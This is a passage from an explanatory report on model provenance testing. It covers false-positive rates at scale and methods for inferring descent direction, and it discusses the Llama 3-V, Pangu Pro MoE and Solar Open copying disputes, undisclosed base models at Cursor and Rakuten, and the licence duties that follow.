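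Heavy fine-tuning is a bigger problem for image generators, at least when the tester sees only the images they produce. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026) reports that its method usually traces lightly changed models to their base, but rarely traces models heavily fine-tuned for a particular visual style.

The same paper found that merged models fall between their parents. This position may reveal that a model is a merge, but it also makes the model less similar to each parent. Merged language models are often easier to trace to a base because their parents usually share one. The Pythia derivatives in Kuditipudi and colleagues' study included models made by averaging several fine-tunes.

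Quantization should do little harm to most tests that compare weights, because rounding hardly changes the weights, but there are exceptions. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compared several fingerprints before and after GPTQ, a common quantization method. ICS, a fingerprint calculated from products of weight matrices, was robust on most models but unstable on OLMo-2-7B. REEF, which compares networks' internal representations of text, and another fingerprint, CREF, kept relatively high similarity.

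A reliable test must give related models high similarity scores after such changes and unrelated models lower ones. A measure that gave every pair of models a score of 0.95 would be unaffected by quantization but useless for identifying descent. Robustness figures therefore need to be reported with scores for unrelated models, preferably ones with the same architecture and similar training data.

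### A 1% error rate and a million pairs

A test that wrongly matches 1% of unrelated pairs may be good enough for checking one suspected pair, but not for searching a large collection. Among a million unrelated pairs, it would produce 10,000 false matches.

Suppose the collection also contains 1,000 related pairs and the test finds 900 of them. Only 8% of its 10,900 reported matches would be correct. The table shows how this share changes with the false-positive rate.

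| False-positive rate | Correct matches | False matches | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 10,000 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 1,000 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| 0.0001% | 900 | 1 | 99.9% |

Testing all the models on Hugging Face would involve far more than a million pairs. Comparing its 2.96 million models with just ten popular bases would take almost 30 million comparisons, and comparing every model with every other would take about 4.4 trillion.

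For this reason, high precision on a benchmark may not carry over to the whole site. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) ran Nikolić and colleagues' test on 160 related and 2,400 unrelated pairs. The test found 91.25% of the related pairs with a precision of 99.32%, which implies 146 correct matches and one false one. At the same error rates, a search of 1,000 related and a million unrelated pairs would give about 913 correct matches and 417 false ones, a precision of 69%. This estimate is rough because its false-positive rate is based on a single error.

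A stricter threshold solves much of the problem if the p-values are exact. To keep the chance of any false match among a million unrelated pairs below 5%, a tester can require a p-value below 0.05 / 1,000,000, or 5 × 10⁻⁸. The faster reordering test can easily produce p-values that small. The version with shuffled copies would need about 20 million copies per pair, instead of 99, to do the same.

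To check that a test without exact p-values falsely matches only one in a million unrelated pairs, researchers would have to run it on several million pairs of models known to be unrelated. These should include hard cases like the two Pythia models, because false matches are probably most common among models with similar training data.

Searching in two stages takes less work. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) treats provenance tests as a first screening before more demanding checks. Its method returns a set of possible ancestors and limits the chance of leaving out a true one. This goal suits a first stage, because the second can remove false candidates but can't recover an ancestor the first missed. For open-weight models, the second stage could compare weights.

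### Which model came first

Even a perfect match between two models doesn't show that the first is the parent of the second. The second could be the parent of the first, or both could be fine-tunes of a third model. Zhu and colleagues say their tests don't distinguish between these cases. Most measures of similarity, including the distances MoTHer uses, are the same in both directions.

The direction of descent matters because a model's licence binds the people who build on it, not the people whose models it was built from. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, add that vulnerabilities pass from parent to child and not the other way. A developer might also claim that a model is more closely related to a well-known model than it really is. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*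 (2026) treats this as a separate problem, in which a test has to tell a direct parent from a more distant ancestor.

Release dates often show which of two related models descends from the other, but they can mislead if a developer kept the parent private or uploaded it late. Li and colleagues instead use a third model from the same family, which they call a witness. Suppose a parent P has two fine-tunes, A and W, and training moved their weights in unrelated directions. On a simplified two-dimensional map, P is at (0, 0), A at (1, 0) and W at (0, 1).

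From P, the directions to the other two models are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0. From A, the directions to P and W are 45° apart, so their cosine similarity is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The model with the lower value is probably the parent. In tests on 176 language models from 16 families, this rule was correct in 95.3% of decisions about known parent–child pairs. Telling parent–child pairs from siblings was harder, with a balanced accuracy of 82.4%.

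The rule works only if the two fine-tunes changed in sufficiently different directions. Li and colleagues show that it requires

ρ < λ / 2

where ρ is the cosine similarity between the two changes and λ is the size of A's change divided by the size of W's. If both changes are the same size and ρ is 0.6, the value is 0.6 seen from the parent but only 0.45 seen from the child, so the rule picks the wrong one. This could easily happen with two versions from one project that used the same training data. It could also happen if A hardly differs from its parent, because λ is then close to zero.

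The choice of witness also affects the result. If W is a fine-tune of A instead of a sibling, it might be at (1, 1) on the map. The value is then 0.71 from P and 0 from A, so the rule wrongly identifies A as the parent of P. Each family in the main test consisted of one base and its descendants. Their relations came from Hugging Face's metadata, so a missing or wrong tag could affect both the choice of witness and the measured accuracy.

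Ogawa and colleagues infer which of two related models descends from the other without using their weights. Fine-tuning a model on medical questions raises the probability it assigns to the correct answers, and models later fine-tuned from it tend to inherit the improvement. If one model has improved only on medicine and another on both medicine and law, the second is more likely to be the child. In 25 small family trees, the method identified the correct parent for 74% of models when it had the actual training examples. Random guessing would have been right about 17% of the time in trees of seven models.

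The method needs a list of all the tasks developers used for fine-tuning, and it assumes that no model in the tree is missing. It also excludes merges. These conditions may hold when a company checks a contractor's work, but they rarely hold for an unknown upload on Hugging Face.

Training order can also indicate direction. If a developer shuffled the data at random, a model that already existed can't contain traces of the new order. If the order is genuine, a match therefore suggests that the suspect came later. But a dishonest accuser could sort any collection of texts by how well the suspect predicts them and present the result as the original training order. The test would then give a tiny p-value even if the suspect's developer had never used the accuser's model. To guard against this suspicion, a developer could publish a cryptographic hash of the training order before the suspect model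 exists. The hash is a short code that fixes the order without revealing it.

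## Three disputed origins: Llama 3-V, Pangu Pro MoE and Solar Open

Public accusations of copying usually start from quick evidence, such as a matching configuration file, a shared mistake or one high similarity score, rather than a formal test with p-values. In June 2024, two developers of Llama 3-V, a model that interprets images, apologised within days of such an accusation. Huawei denied an accusation against its Pangu Pro MoE in July 2025, and the matter remains open. In January 2026, the person who had accused the South Korean company Upstage of copying another model to make Solar Open apologised to the company.

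### Llama 3-V and the bamboo slips

Two Stanford computer science students and a graduate of the University of Southern California released Llama 3-V on 29 May 2024. They meant it to rival closed models such as GPT-4V, and it reached the top five of Hugging Face's trending list, according to ScheerPost's *Stanford University Team Issues Apology Over Allegations of Copying Chinese Project* (2024). The name suggested that Meta's Llama 3 was its base.

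On 2 June, a GitHub user reported that Llama 3-V had the same structure and configuration file as MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, which the Chinese startup ModelBest had released in May. The date comes from a timeline labelled as AI-generated in Caixin Global's *Stanford Students Apologize After Being Accused of Copying Chinese AI Model* (2024), but Yicai Global's *Stanford AI Team Says Sorry for Plagiarizing LLM Code* also reports the match.

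A matching configuration file is weak evidence of copied weights, because a developer can copy a network's shape and train new weights, as OpenLLaMA's developers did.

The stronger evidence was that Llama 3-V could read the Tsinghua Bamboo Slips, a collection of Chinese texts from the Warring States period (475–221 BC). Liu Zhiyuan, ModelBest's chief scientist and a professor at Tsinghua University, told Xinhua that the MiniCPM team had scanned and annotated the slips word by word and had never published the data. In SHINE's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model*, Liu adds that "even the error examples are the same" for the two models.

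The shared errors are stronger evidence of a common origin than the shared ability, because two models may learn the right reading of a character from separate sources, but there are many ways to misread it. Suppose two independent models misread the same ten characters, and each character has 20 equally plausible wrong readings. The chance that their readings match on all ten is 1 in 20¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion. With only two plausible wrong readings per character, it is 1 in 1,024. The press reports don't include the number of matching errors, so nobody can calculate the real figure from them.

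The errors and the matching configuration file make copied weights much more likely than the alternative, which is that somebody trained another model on MiniCPM's answers to pictures of the slips. That could have copied the errors without copying any weights, but the developers of a general image model had little reason to do it for one collection of ancient texts, and they would have had only a few weeks.

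MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 builds on Llama 3. If Llama 3-V was a copy of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, its name referred to the original base model but not to the model it was copied from.

The two Stanford students apologised on 2 June. The South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project* reports that they conceded "our architecture is very similar". They also said the third developer had written the code and that they had lost contact with him. China Daily found that his account on X was private and his website was gone. The team took the model offline. Christopher Manning, the director of Stanford's AI laboratory, said he knew nothing about the project.

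The apology ended the public dispute but left some facts unclear. The students acknowledged a similar architecture, which is a smaller admission than copied weights. Their account doesn't make clear exactly what the third developer did, and he may describe events differently. Taking the model offline also made it harder for outsiders to compare its weights with MiniCPM's.

*SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for detecting copied language models, counts the case as a practical success for fingerprinting, which compares distinctive features that models already have. That is fair if the ability to read the bamboo slips counts as such a feature. The case wasn't a success for statistics on weights, which don't appear in the press accounts.

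### Pangu Pro MoE and the layer fingerprint

Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June 2025. The model has 72 billion parameters and is a mixture of experts, meaning each layer contains several parallel feed-forward blocks ("experts") and uses only some of them for each token. Huawei presented it as its own model, trained on its Ascend chips.

On 4 July, a group called HonestAGI posted *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) on GitHub. The paper argued that Huawei had started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. That model has one feed-forward block per layer, but a developer can turn such a model into a mixture of experts by copying the block several times and training the model further, a technique called upcycling. Alibaba's Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, made from Qwen-1.8B, is a documented example.

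The paper lists six authors, but their identities are uncertain. zhangxinyue (2025) reports on the Chinese business site TMTPost that the unnamed person behind the paper claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica.

#### How the fingerprint works

The method uses four matrices in each layer's attention mechanism, the part of the network that relates tokens to one another. These are the query, key, value and output matrices. For one type of matrix, the procedure has three steps:

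1. In each layer l, calculate the standard deviation σₗ of all the numbers in the matrix. A matrix with millions of weights becomes one number, which measures how widely the weights spread.
2. Put these numbers in order from the first layer to the last. Subtract their average and divide by their standard deviation, so that only the shape of the curve remains.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two models' curves. If one model has fewer layers, stretch its curve to the same length by interpolation.

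A correlation of 1 means that the spread rises and falls in the same way through both networks, and 0 means there is no linear relation. Shuffling the hidden units to disguise a model's origin defeats simple comparisons of weights, but it doesn't change a matrix's standard deviation, so it doesn't affect this correlation.

| Matrix | Correlation between Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|
| Query | 0.867 |
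| Key | 0.928 |
| Value | 0.939 |
| Output | 0.973 |
| Average | 0.927 |

Yoon and colleagues compared twelve models and found that most other pairs had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. Among the known derivatives they also checked, Nvidia's fine-tune of Llama 3.1 70B and two community fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-7B had almost the same curves as their parents. The upcycled Qwen1.5-MoE, the closest parallel to Pangu's alleged history, kept "strong similarities" to its parent.

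#### Technical objections

According to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, critics objected that the fingerprint also finds correlations between unrelated models. The paper's figures give this some support. Correlations within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, and the family includes different sizes that Alibaba may well have trained separately. If so, models trained on similar data with similar methods can reach a correlation of 0.9, not far below 0.927, without sharing any weights.

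HonestAGI later conceded part of the point, acknowledging on its project page, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (re-uploaded by the GitHub user sweetsky123), that some models may overlap in their value and output matrices. These two matrices have the highest correlations in the table. The evidence therefore depends more on the lower correlations in the query and key matrices.

A trend shared by many networks could cause false matches. Suppose the standard deviations in a four-layer model are 0.010, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.040, and those in an unrelated model are 0.020, 0.030, 0.040 and 0.060. The correlation is 0.98 because both sets rise with depth. Real curves have dozens of points and more complicated shapes, but neighbouring layers tend to be similar, so 40 layers provide much less evidence than 40 independent measurements.

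The comparison group was also too small to show how often independent models reach 0.927. Its twelve models make only 66 pairs, some of them between related models. A better check would use many independently trained models of about the same size, and more than one upcycled model.

The fingerprint can also miss a copy. If a developer doubles every number in a layer's value matrix (and any bias that goes with it) and halves every number in the output matrix, the layer gives the same result, but both standard deviations change. Scaling different layers by different amounts would distort the curves, so a low correlation would not have ruled out copying by Huawei.

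Critics also pointed out that the paper cites studies that don't exist. This is a good reason to doubt that it was prepared carefully, but it doesn't change the correlations, which anyone with the two sets of weights can recalculate. The paper is also weak where it goes beyond the statistics to discuss Huawei's motives and suggests that the main contributors probably knew of misconduct, which standard deviations can't show.

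HonestAGI responded to the criticism with more comparisons, reporting that Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B also had similar curves for their normalization weights and for the bias terms in their attention layers, which are small constants added to the queries, keys and values. Qwen models had these biases up to version 2.5, while most other open models had dropped them. Pangu may have them only because Huawei copied the design choice. It is harder to explain the similar pattern in their values that way, but this comparison relies on the same kind of calculation and has the same problem with shared trends.

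#### Huawei's denial

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab responded on 5 July that Pangu Pro MoE was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to the statement quoted in The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied* (2025). The lab also pointed to its architectural innovations and described the model as the first large-scale one built entirely on Ascend chips.

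Huawei could have done all its own training on Ascend chips and still have started from Qwen, because a developer can load another company's weights onto those chips and continue training.

Huawei's published code also contained a 2024 copyright notice from Alibaba's Qwen team, which the accusers cited as evidence. According to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*, the lab replied that some of its code followed common open-source practice and that it had respected the licences and marked the components. This is a reasonable answer about the code, because developers often reuse the programs that run a model, and a copyright notice in such a program doesn't show where the weights came from.

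Press reports of the statement mention no training logs or early checkpoints, which could have answered the question about the weights more directly.

#### The anonymous letter

On 6 July, somebody who claimed to work on Pangu at Noah's Ark Lab published a long letter on GitHub with the title *盘古之殇* (roughly, "The Tragedy of Pangu"). The letter contains allegations, none of which outsiders have confirmed:

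- A separate group within the lab made an earlier 135-billion-parameter Pangu model by enlarging Qwen 1.5 110B. The result had 82 layers, while the older Pangu model it supposedly came from had 107, and its code still used the name Qwen.
- The same group made Pangu Pro MoE by continuing the training of Qwen2.5-14B. It used so much computing power to hide the origin that it could have trained a comparable model from scratch.
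- The group also built a 718-billion-parameter model on DeepSeek-V3.

The letter's author insists that another team honestly trained two Pangu models from scratch: the later 135-billion-parameter Pangu Ultra and a separate 718-billion-parameter model.

The author admits that some of the account comes from colleagues and offers no internal records, for fear of being identified. The many details about offices, schedules and model versions make it plausible that the author knew the lab, but they don't show that the claims about weights are true. The author also concedes that HonestAGI's analysis may not be strong enough.

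The letter appeared two days after the paper, so its author already knew which Qwen model HonestAGI had named. A claim that named Qwen2.5-14B before the analysis would have been much stronger evidence. Several people who claimed to be on Huawei's team also sent HonestAGI messages supporting the accusation, but HonestAGI said it couldn't verify who they were.

#### Why the case remains open

The original GitHub page disappeared within days, and its re-uploaded copy became read-only on 31 July. In August, Shao and colleagues wrote that several studies suggested Pangu Pro MoE "may have been developed based on Qwen-2.5". They also wrote that it is uncertain how reliable fingerprinting is in general.

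The published evidence justifies suspicion but doesn't prove that Huawei used Qwen's weights. Huawei and Alibaba both published their models' weights, so outsiders could make a better comparison. For example, they could use Zhu and colleagues' test, which matches units of the gate and up projections, to compare each of Pangu's experts with the feed-forward block in the corresponding Qwen layer. If Huawei upcycled Qwen, many units should still match, unless later training was heavy enough to erase the similarity. Such matches would be much harder to attribute to a common trend than two similar curves.

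### Solar Open and the normalization weights

Upstage developed Solar Open 100B, a 100-billion-parameter model, for a South Korean government project to build independent foundation models. Five teams were taking part, and the government was about to eliminate one. The Ministry of Science and ICT required models trained "from scratch". According to KoreaTechDesk, this meant that training had to start from random weights and be fully traceable, and that any reuse of pre-trained weights would disqualify a model.

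On 1 January 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of the startup Sionic AI, claimed that Solar Open was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The main evidence was a cosine similarity of 96.8% between some of the two models' normalization weights. Ko also pointed to similarities in the tokenizer and code.

Normalization keeps the values passing through a network within a stable range. Each normalization step ends by multiplying every value by its own trained weight, which normally starts at 1. In Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air, each step has 4,096 of these weights. Training changes the weights, but most stay positive.

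#### Why 0.99 can mean nothing

If all the weights are positive and close to 1, any two lists of them point in nearly the same direction and so have a high cosine similarity, whatever their details. Take two lists of three weights:

a = (1.0, 1.1, 0.9)
b = (1.1, 0.9, 1.0)

Multiplying the matching weights and adding the products gives 1.10 + 0.99 + 0.90 = 2.99. Each vector has a squared length of 1.00 + 1.21 + 0.81 = 3.02. The cosine similarity is

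2.99 / 3.02 = 0.99

The lists look almost identical by this measure, yet a has its highest weight where b has its lowest. Correlation removes the common part by first subtracting each list's average, which is 1.0 in both cases:

a − 1 = (0, 0.1, −0.1)
b − 1 = (0.1, −0.1, 0)

The products now add up to −0.01, and each squared length is 0.02, so the correlation is

−0.01 / 0.02 = −0.5

The high cosine similarity came entirely from the shared average. The weights' variation around that average, which might reveal a common origin, has a weak negative correlation between the models.

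Sionic AI, the accuser's own company, found the same problem in the real models. Its *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* recalculated the comparison and added two others, one with INTELLECT-3, a known fine-tune of GLM-4.5-Air, and one with Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE, which has no known connection to either Solar or GLM.

| Pair | Cosine similarity | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3 (known derivative) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
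| GLM-4.5-Air and Solar Open | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| GLM-4.5-Air and Phi-3.5-MoE | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Solar Open and Phi-3.5-MoE | 0.99 | 0.02 |

The figures for Phi seem to come from the most similar layers, while the 0.95 for Solar Open and GLM is an average over all layers. Solar Open and GLM also reached 0.99 in their most similar layer. Solar Open's cosine similarity to Phi, an unrelated Microsoft model, was therefore about as high as its similarity to GLM, its alleged parent.

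Sionic AI also compared every layer of Solar Open with every layer of GLM. Matching layers had an average cosine similarity of 0.950, and layers from different positions had 0.940. If Solar Open were derived from GLM, matching layers should be much more similar than layers from different positions.

Fine-tuning changed more than 90% of INTELLECT-3's normalization weights in the first three layers, though by tiny amounts, and fewer than 10% from the fourteenth layer on. If the developers had frozen these weights, the model's perfect correlation would mean little.

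#### Upstage's training records

On 2 January, before the recalculation, Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, held a public session for about 70 people from industry and government, with about 2,000 others watching at once on YouTube. According to DigitalToday, Kim presented training logs and checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different points in training.

KoreaTechDesk reports that the records showed a typical training run from random weights, in which loss started high and gradually fell while scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, rose. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. A model that gives all of Solar Open's roughly 196,000 tokens equal probability has a loss of ln(196,000), or about 12.2. A fine-tune of a finished model with its original tokenizer would start far lower. Replacing the tokenizer could raise the loss at first, but it should then fall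 much faster than it would from random weights.

The checkpoints are harder to fake than a chart. Anyone who has them can measure how well each one performs and check whether its weights could plausibly have developed into the next one's. They can also compare GLM with the earliest checkpoint, which has had the least training that could obscure a connection.

Some of Upstage's other arguments were weaker. Kim said the disputed weights made up only 0.0004% of the model, and that the comparison therefore showed the other 99.9996% to be completely different. The first figure is about right, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the accuser hadn't compared the other weights. KoreaTechDesk repeated the mistake by reporting that only 0.0004% of the parameters "matched".

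The tokenizer figures were more useful. Solar Open shares about 80,000 tokens with GLM, which is 41% of Solar Open's vocabulary and about 53% of GLM's roughly 150,000 tokens. Kim said that tokenizers from the same family usually overlap by more than 70%. Both percentages are below that, so the tokenizer is probably Upstage's own work. But developers can replace a tokenizer and keep the rest of a model, so this doesn't establish the origin of the weights.

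Kim also acknowledged that Upstage had used open-source code from Hugging Face for running the model and had since corrected the wording of the licence notice. As with Pangu, whether the developer reused code is a separate question from whether it reused weights.

#### The accuser's apology

Ko apologised on 3 January. Ko said in a statement quoted in Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* that the model's national importance had seemed to justify going public before further internal checks and cross-verification. Science minister Baek Kyung-hoon praised both companies for the debate.

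The apology was for how Ko had made the accusation, but Sionic AI also withdrew the technical basis for it in a later analysis. The company did not claim that the accusation was false. It wrote that normalization weights alone aren't enough to determine whether one model derives from another, and it recommended methods that examine more of the network.

The ministry planned another round of verification before its January evaluation. DigitalToday reported that Upstage was still in the government project in June 2026, which suggests that officials found nothing disqualifying, though it isn't a published finding about the weights. The records shown in public came from Upstage itself, so how far they can be trusted depends partly on how closely outside experts could examine the checkpoints.

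### Which evidence settled what

ModelBest's unpublished data settled the dispute quickly because the students had no good alternative explanation for the matching errors. Few developers can count on such evidence, because it requires training data that nobody else has and an ability that survives in the copy. Some developers create it by training a hidden marker, or watermark, into a model, but Shao and colleagues point out that nobody can add one to a model that is already public.

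Outsiders can check weight statistics without anyone's cooperation. This helped the accused in the Solar Open dispute, where one known derivative and one unrelated model were enough to show that a similarity of 0.99 was normal. HonestAGI avoids the error in that accusation by using correlation, which subtracts the averages first, but it still needs more comparisons to show how unusual 0.927 is.

Training records can rule out more possible parents than either kind of evidence. A comparison with GLM can at best show that Solar Open doesn't descend from GLM, while genuine records that begin with random weights rule out every possible parent. But only the developer has these records. Upstage had a strong reason to show them, because its place in the government project depended on training from scratch. Huawei faced no comparable requirement.

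Admissions and apologies can end a dispute, but neither the Llama 3-V students' statement nor Ko's explained where the models' weights came from. The students admitted to a similar architecture and attributed the code to someone else, and Ko apologised for publishing too soon.

Upstage did describe one such origin in July 2026, when it introduced the successor to the disputed model. According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), about 2.3% of the new model's 250 billion parameters started from the weights of the first Solar Open, and Upstage trained the model on 10 trillion tokens. A similarity score for the whole model could easily miss these inherited parameters, which number nearly 6 billion. Read literally, the ministry's ban on pre-trained weights would cover them, even though they came from Upstage's own earlier model.

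## Products that did not name their base model, and the rules on naming it

Huawei and Upstage denied that they had started from another company's weights. In March 2026, Cursor and Rakuten each released a model without naming its base. Cursor's staff confirmed the base within hours, after an outsider had found it. Rakuten's model card still does not name one.

### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

Cursor makes a code editor in which an AI agent writes and changes software. On 19 March 2026 it released Composer 2, a model that customers use through Cursor's product. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2* (2026) called the model "frontier-level at coding" and credited its improvement to "our first continued pretraining run". Continued pretraining means training an existing model further on a large amount of text, so the phrase implied a base model, but the announcement didn't name it.

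A developer who posts as Fynn found the name in less than a day. According to VentureBeat, Fynn sent the editor's traffic through a proxy server, which made it possible to read the requests, and found this model identifier in one of them:

`accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`

Anysphere makes Cursor, and Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The letters "rl" presumably stand for reinforcement learning, and "0317" may be the date 17 March.

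The identifier was only a label and could have been wrong, but Cursor had written it for its own use and had no obvious reason to make it misleading. Finding it took some luck. Fynn noted that the previous model, Composer 1.5, had blocked this kind of interception, and Cursor soon blocked it again. Without the identifier, outsiders would have had only the model's answers as evidence of its base.

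Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, confirmed the connection to Kimi. Dataconomy quotes his estimate that only about "1/4 of the compute spent on the final model came from the base". Aman Sanger, a co-founder, said Cursor should have mentioned Kimi from the start.

Tech Newsday's *Cursor's Composer 2 launch sparks scrutiny over undisclosed model foundation* reports that Moonshot first raised a possible breach of its licence. Soon after, on 20 March, Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a post quoted by Willison (2026) and wrote that Cursor used Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks AI, under "an authorized commercial partnership".

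Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), published later that month, names Kimi K2.5 and describes how Cursor chose it. Cursor compared candidate models by how well they predicted the company's own code, what they knew about programming, how well they kept track of a program's state, and how efficiently they would run. It then trained Kimi mostly on code, gave it a short round of supervised training on programming tasks, and used reinforcement learning in simulated editor sessions. Fynn had called Composer 2 "just Kimi K2.5 with RL", which leaves out the first two training steps.

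Cursor also used a Qwen model in a smaller experiment described in the technical report, though Composer 2 does not descend from it. Cursor found that models that predict code better after the first stage also do better in reinforcement learning.

In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush, writing for Cursor, calls Kimi K2.5 an "open base model" and thanks its developers. In April, the original announcement linked to the report but still didn't mention Kimi. Cursor also built Composer 2.5, released in May, on Kimi K2.5, and this time disclosed the base model. By then Cursor was also training new models from scratch, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

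### Rakuten AI 3.0 and DeepSeek-V3

Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, presented Rakuten AI 3.0 as "Japan's largest domestically developed high-performance AI model", according to KOCPC's *Rakuten Group Releases Powerful Japanese-Made Rakuten AI 3.0 Open-Source Model* (2026). The model came out of GENIAC, a government-backed project that supplied some of the computing power.

In its model card, Rakuten (2026) credits "the best from the open-source community" along with its own bilingual data, engineering and research. It states that the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, but does not name a base model.

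Unlike Cursor, Rakuten published its weights, so anyone could read the files that came with them. Coinlive reports that users found the entry "deepseek_v3" in `config.json`, and that the model's size and context length matched those of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model. These matches count as one piece of evidence, because a developer who copies DeepSeek's configuration automatically gets the same size and context length. As with Llama 3-V, the matches don't show where the weights came from.

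Rakuten probably did start from DeepSeek's weights. A company that had trained a model of this size from scratch would have had little reason to credit the open-source community so prominently. But this is an inference, because Coinlive reports that Rakuten didn't disclose the source. Both companies published their weights, so a test such as Zhu and colleagues' could settle the question.

The user aixsatoshi published *RakutenAI-3.0-AWQ*, a quantized copy of Rakuten's model, and correctly named that model as its parent. The copy's model tree stops there because Rakuten did not name a base model. If Rakuten did use DeepSeek's weights, a count of DeepSeek's descendants misses both models.

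Other Japanese developers may have made similar choices. Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing* mentions reports that six of ten major Japanese models use DeepSeek or Qwen "architectures". It is unclear from the word "architectures" how many of the six reused the weights and how many copied only the design.

### Why a company might keep quiet

VentureBeat suggests two reasons Cursor did not name its base model. Investors valued Cursor at nearly $30 billion on the premise that it was an AI research company, and naming another company's model could have weakened that impression. A Chinese base model could also worry government and business customers. Rakuten had a similar incentive, because it was presenting its model as a domestic achievement made with public support.

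Companies also have less embarrassing reasons not to name a base model. Cursor spent time and money testing possible bases, and if it named its choice, competitors could use the result for free. Robinson also said that Composer 2 performed very differently from Kimi on benchmarks. A customer who hears that a product "is Kimi" may expect the same strengths and faults, which would be wrong after so much further training.

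These arguments are stronger against naming the base in a headline than in the documentation. A customer who knows the base can check its licence, read other people's safety tests of it and find out whether a newly discovered flaw might affect the product. Further training may have removed the flaw, but a customer who doesn't know the base has no reason to ask whether it did. VentureBeat advises companies that buy AI tools to find out which model the tools are built on, for compliance and security reasons.

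It is easier to lose track of a base model when a hosting company supplies it. *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code* notes that Cursor obtained Kimi through Fireworks, a third party. Somebody who downloads a model from Hugging Face sees its card and licence, but customers of a product that uses the model through a host may see neither.

The question will probably come up again, because companies that want a very large open-weight base have had mostly Chinese models to choose from. VentureBeat notes that Google's largest Gemma 3 model had 27 billion parameters, and that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b uses 5.1 billion parameters per token, compared with 32 billion for Kimi K2.5.

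### What the licences require

Licences differ in what a company must name, where it must name it, and whether the duty applies if customers never receive a copy of the model.

| Licence | Main duties toward the original developer | Does it cover a model offered only as a service? |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | Keep the copyright notice and licence text with every copy | No |
| Apache 2.0 | Pass on the licence and existing notices, and mark changed files | No |
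| Llama 3.1 | Pass on the licence, display "Built with Llama", and begin the names of derivative models with "Llama" | Yes, for the display |
| Kimi K2.5 (modified MIT) | As for MIT, and display the model's name in large commercial products | Yes, above a threshold |

The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences were written for ordinary software, and their notice terms apply when somebody distributes a copy. A company that fine-tunes a model under either licence and runs it only on its own servers isn't distributing it, so it normally has no duty to tell customers about the base. A company that distributes its model can meet the terms by including a text file, which few users will open.

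Meta's Llama licences require products that use Llama to display a "Built with Llama" notice on a website, in the interface or in the documentation. They also require distributed models that a developer made or improved with Llama to have "Llama" in their names, but people often seem to ignore this rule. Many models under the earlier Llama 3 licence, which had a similar rule, don't have "llama" in their names. According to IntuitionLabs, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax licences also contain naming or "Built with" terms.

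Moonshot's condition applies to commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, according to Vibecoded's *Cursor's Composer 2 Is Built on Kimi K2.5*. Tech Newsday reports that Cursor exceeded the revenue limit and that its interface showed only the name Composer 2. Under the public licence, this would probably have been a breach. But a model's owner can offer a business customer different terms, and Moonshot called Cursor's use authorised. It is unclear from the public statements whether the agreement waived the display requirement.

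Rakuten's duties depend on which version of DeepSeek-V3 it used, if it used one. The first version came with DeepSeek's own licence, which ScanCode LicenseDB's *DeepSeek License Agreement v1.0* classifies as "source-available" rather than open source. That licence restricts some uses and requires developers to pass the restrictions on, and Apache 2.0 alone would not pass them on. SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek releases improved V3 model under MIT license* (2025) reports that DeepSeek released an updated V3 under the MIT licence in March 2025. If Rakuten started from the updated version, it could release its own work under Apache 2.0 as long as it kept DeepSeek's notice.

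Courts may also not enforce all these terms. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) notes that there is no settled precedent on whether copyright protects model weights. Copyright requires human authorship, but a training algorithm sets the weights. If copyright does not protect weights, the licence might not bind a developer who merely downloaded them. A company that signed a contract with the owner or a host would still be bound by that contract.

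### How often licences conflict

Duan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Current Model Licensing Practices are Dragging Us into a Quagmire*, argue that reuse has already made much of Hugging Face legally inconsistent. They describe three problems:

- **Mismatch:** A developer publishes a model under a licence written for software or for content such as text and images.
- **Proliferation:** A developer reuses something under a copyleft licence, which requires derivatives to keep the same terms, but releases the result under different ones.
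- **Conflict:** The licences of the parts that went into a model have terms that are incompatible with one another or with the model's own licence.

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) give the example of MixLoRA, which has an Apache 2.0 licence although it is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2. Someone who reads only that licence would not learn about Meta's terms for Llama 2.

According to a summary of the 2025 paper's conference talk, Duan and colleagues found licence conflicts in more than half of the "qualified" models, those that met the study's criteria. This is far more than the share of parent–child pairs with different licences in Laufer and colleagues' census, but the two figures measure different things. A change from MIT to Apache 2.0 counts as a difference but need not be a conflict if the developer keeps the MIT notice. A model can also have the same licence as its parent but conflict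 with the licence of its training data.

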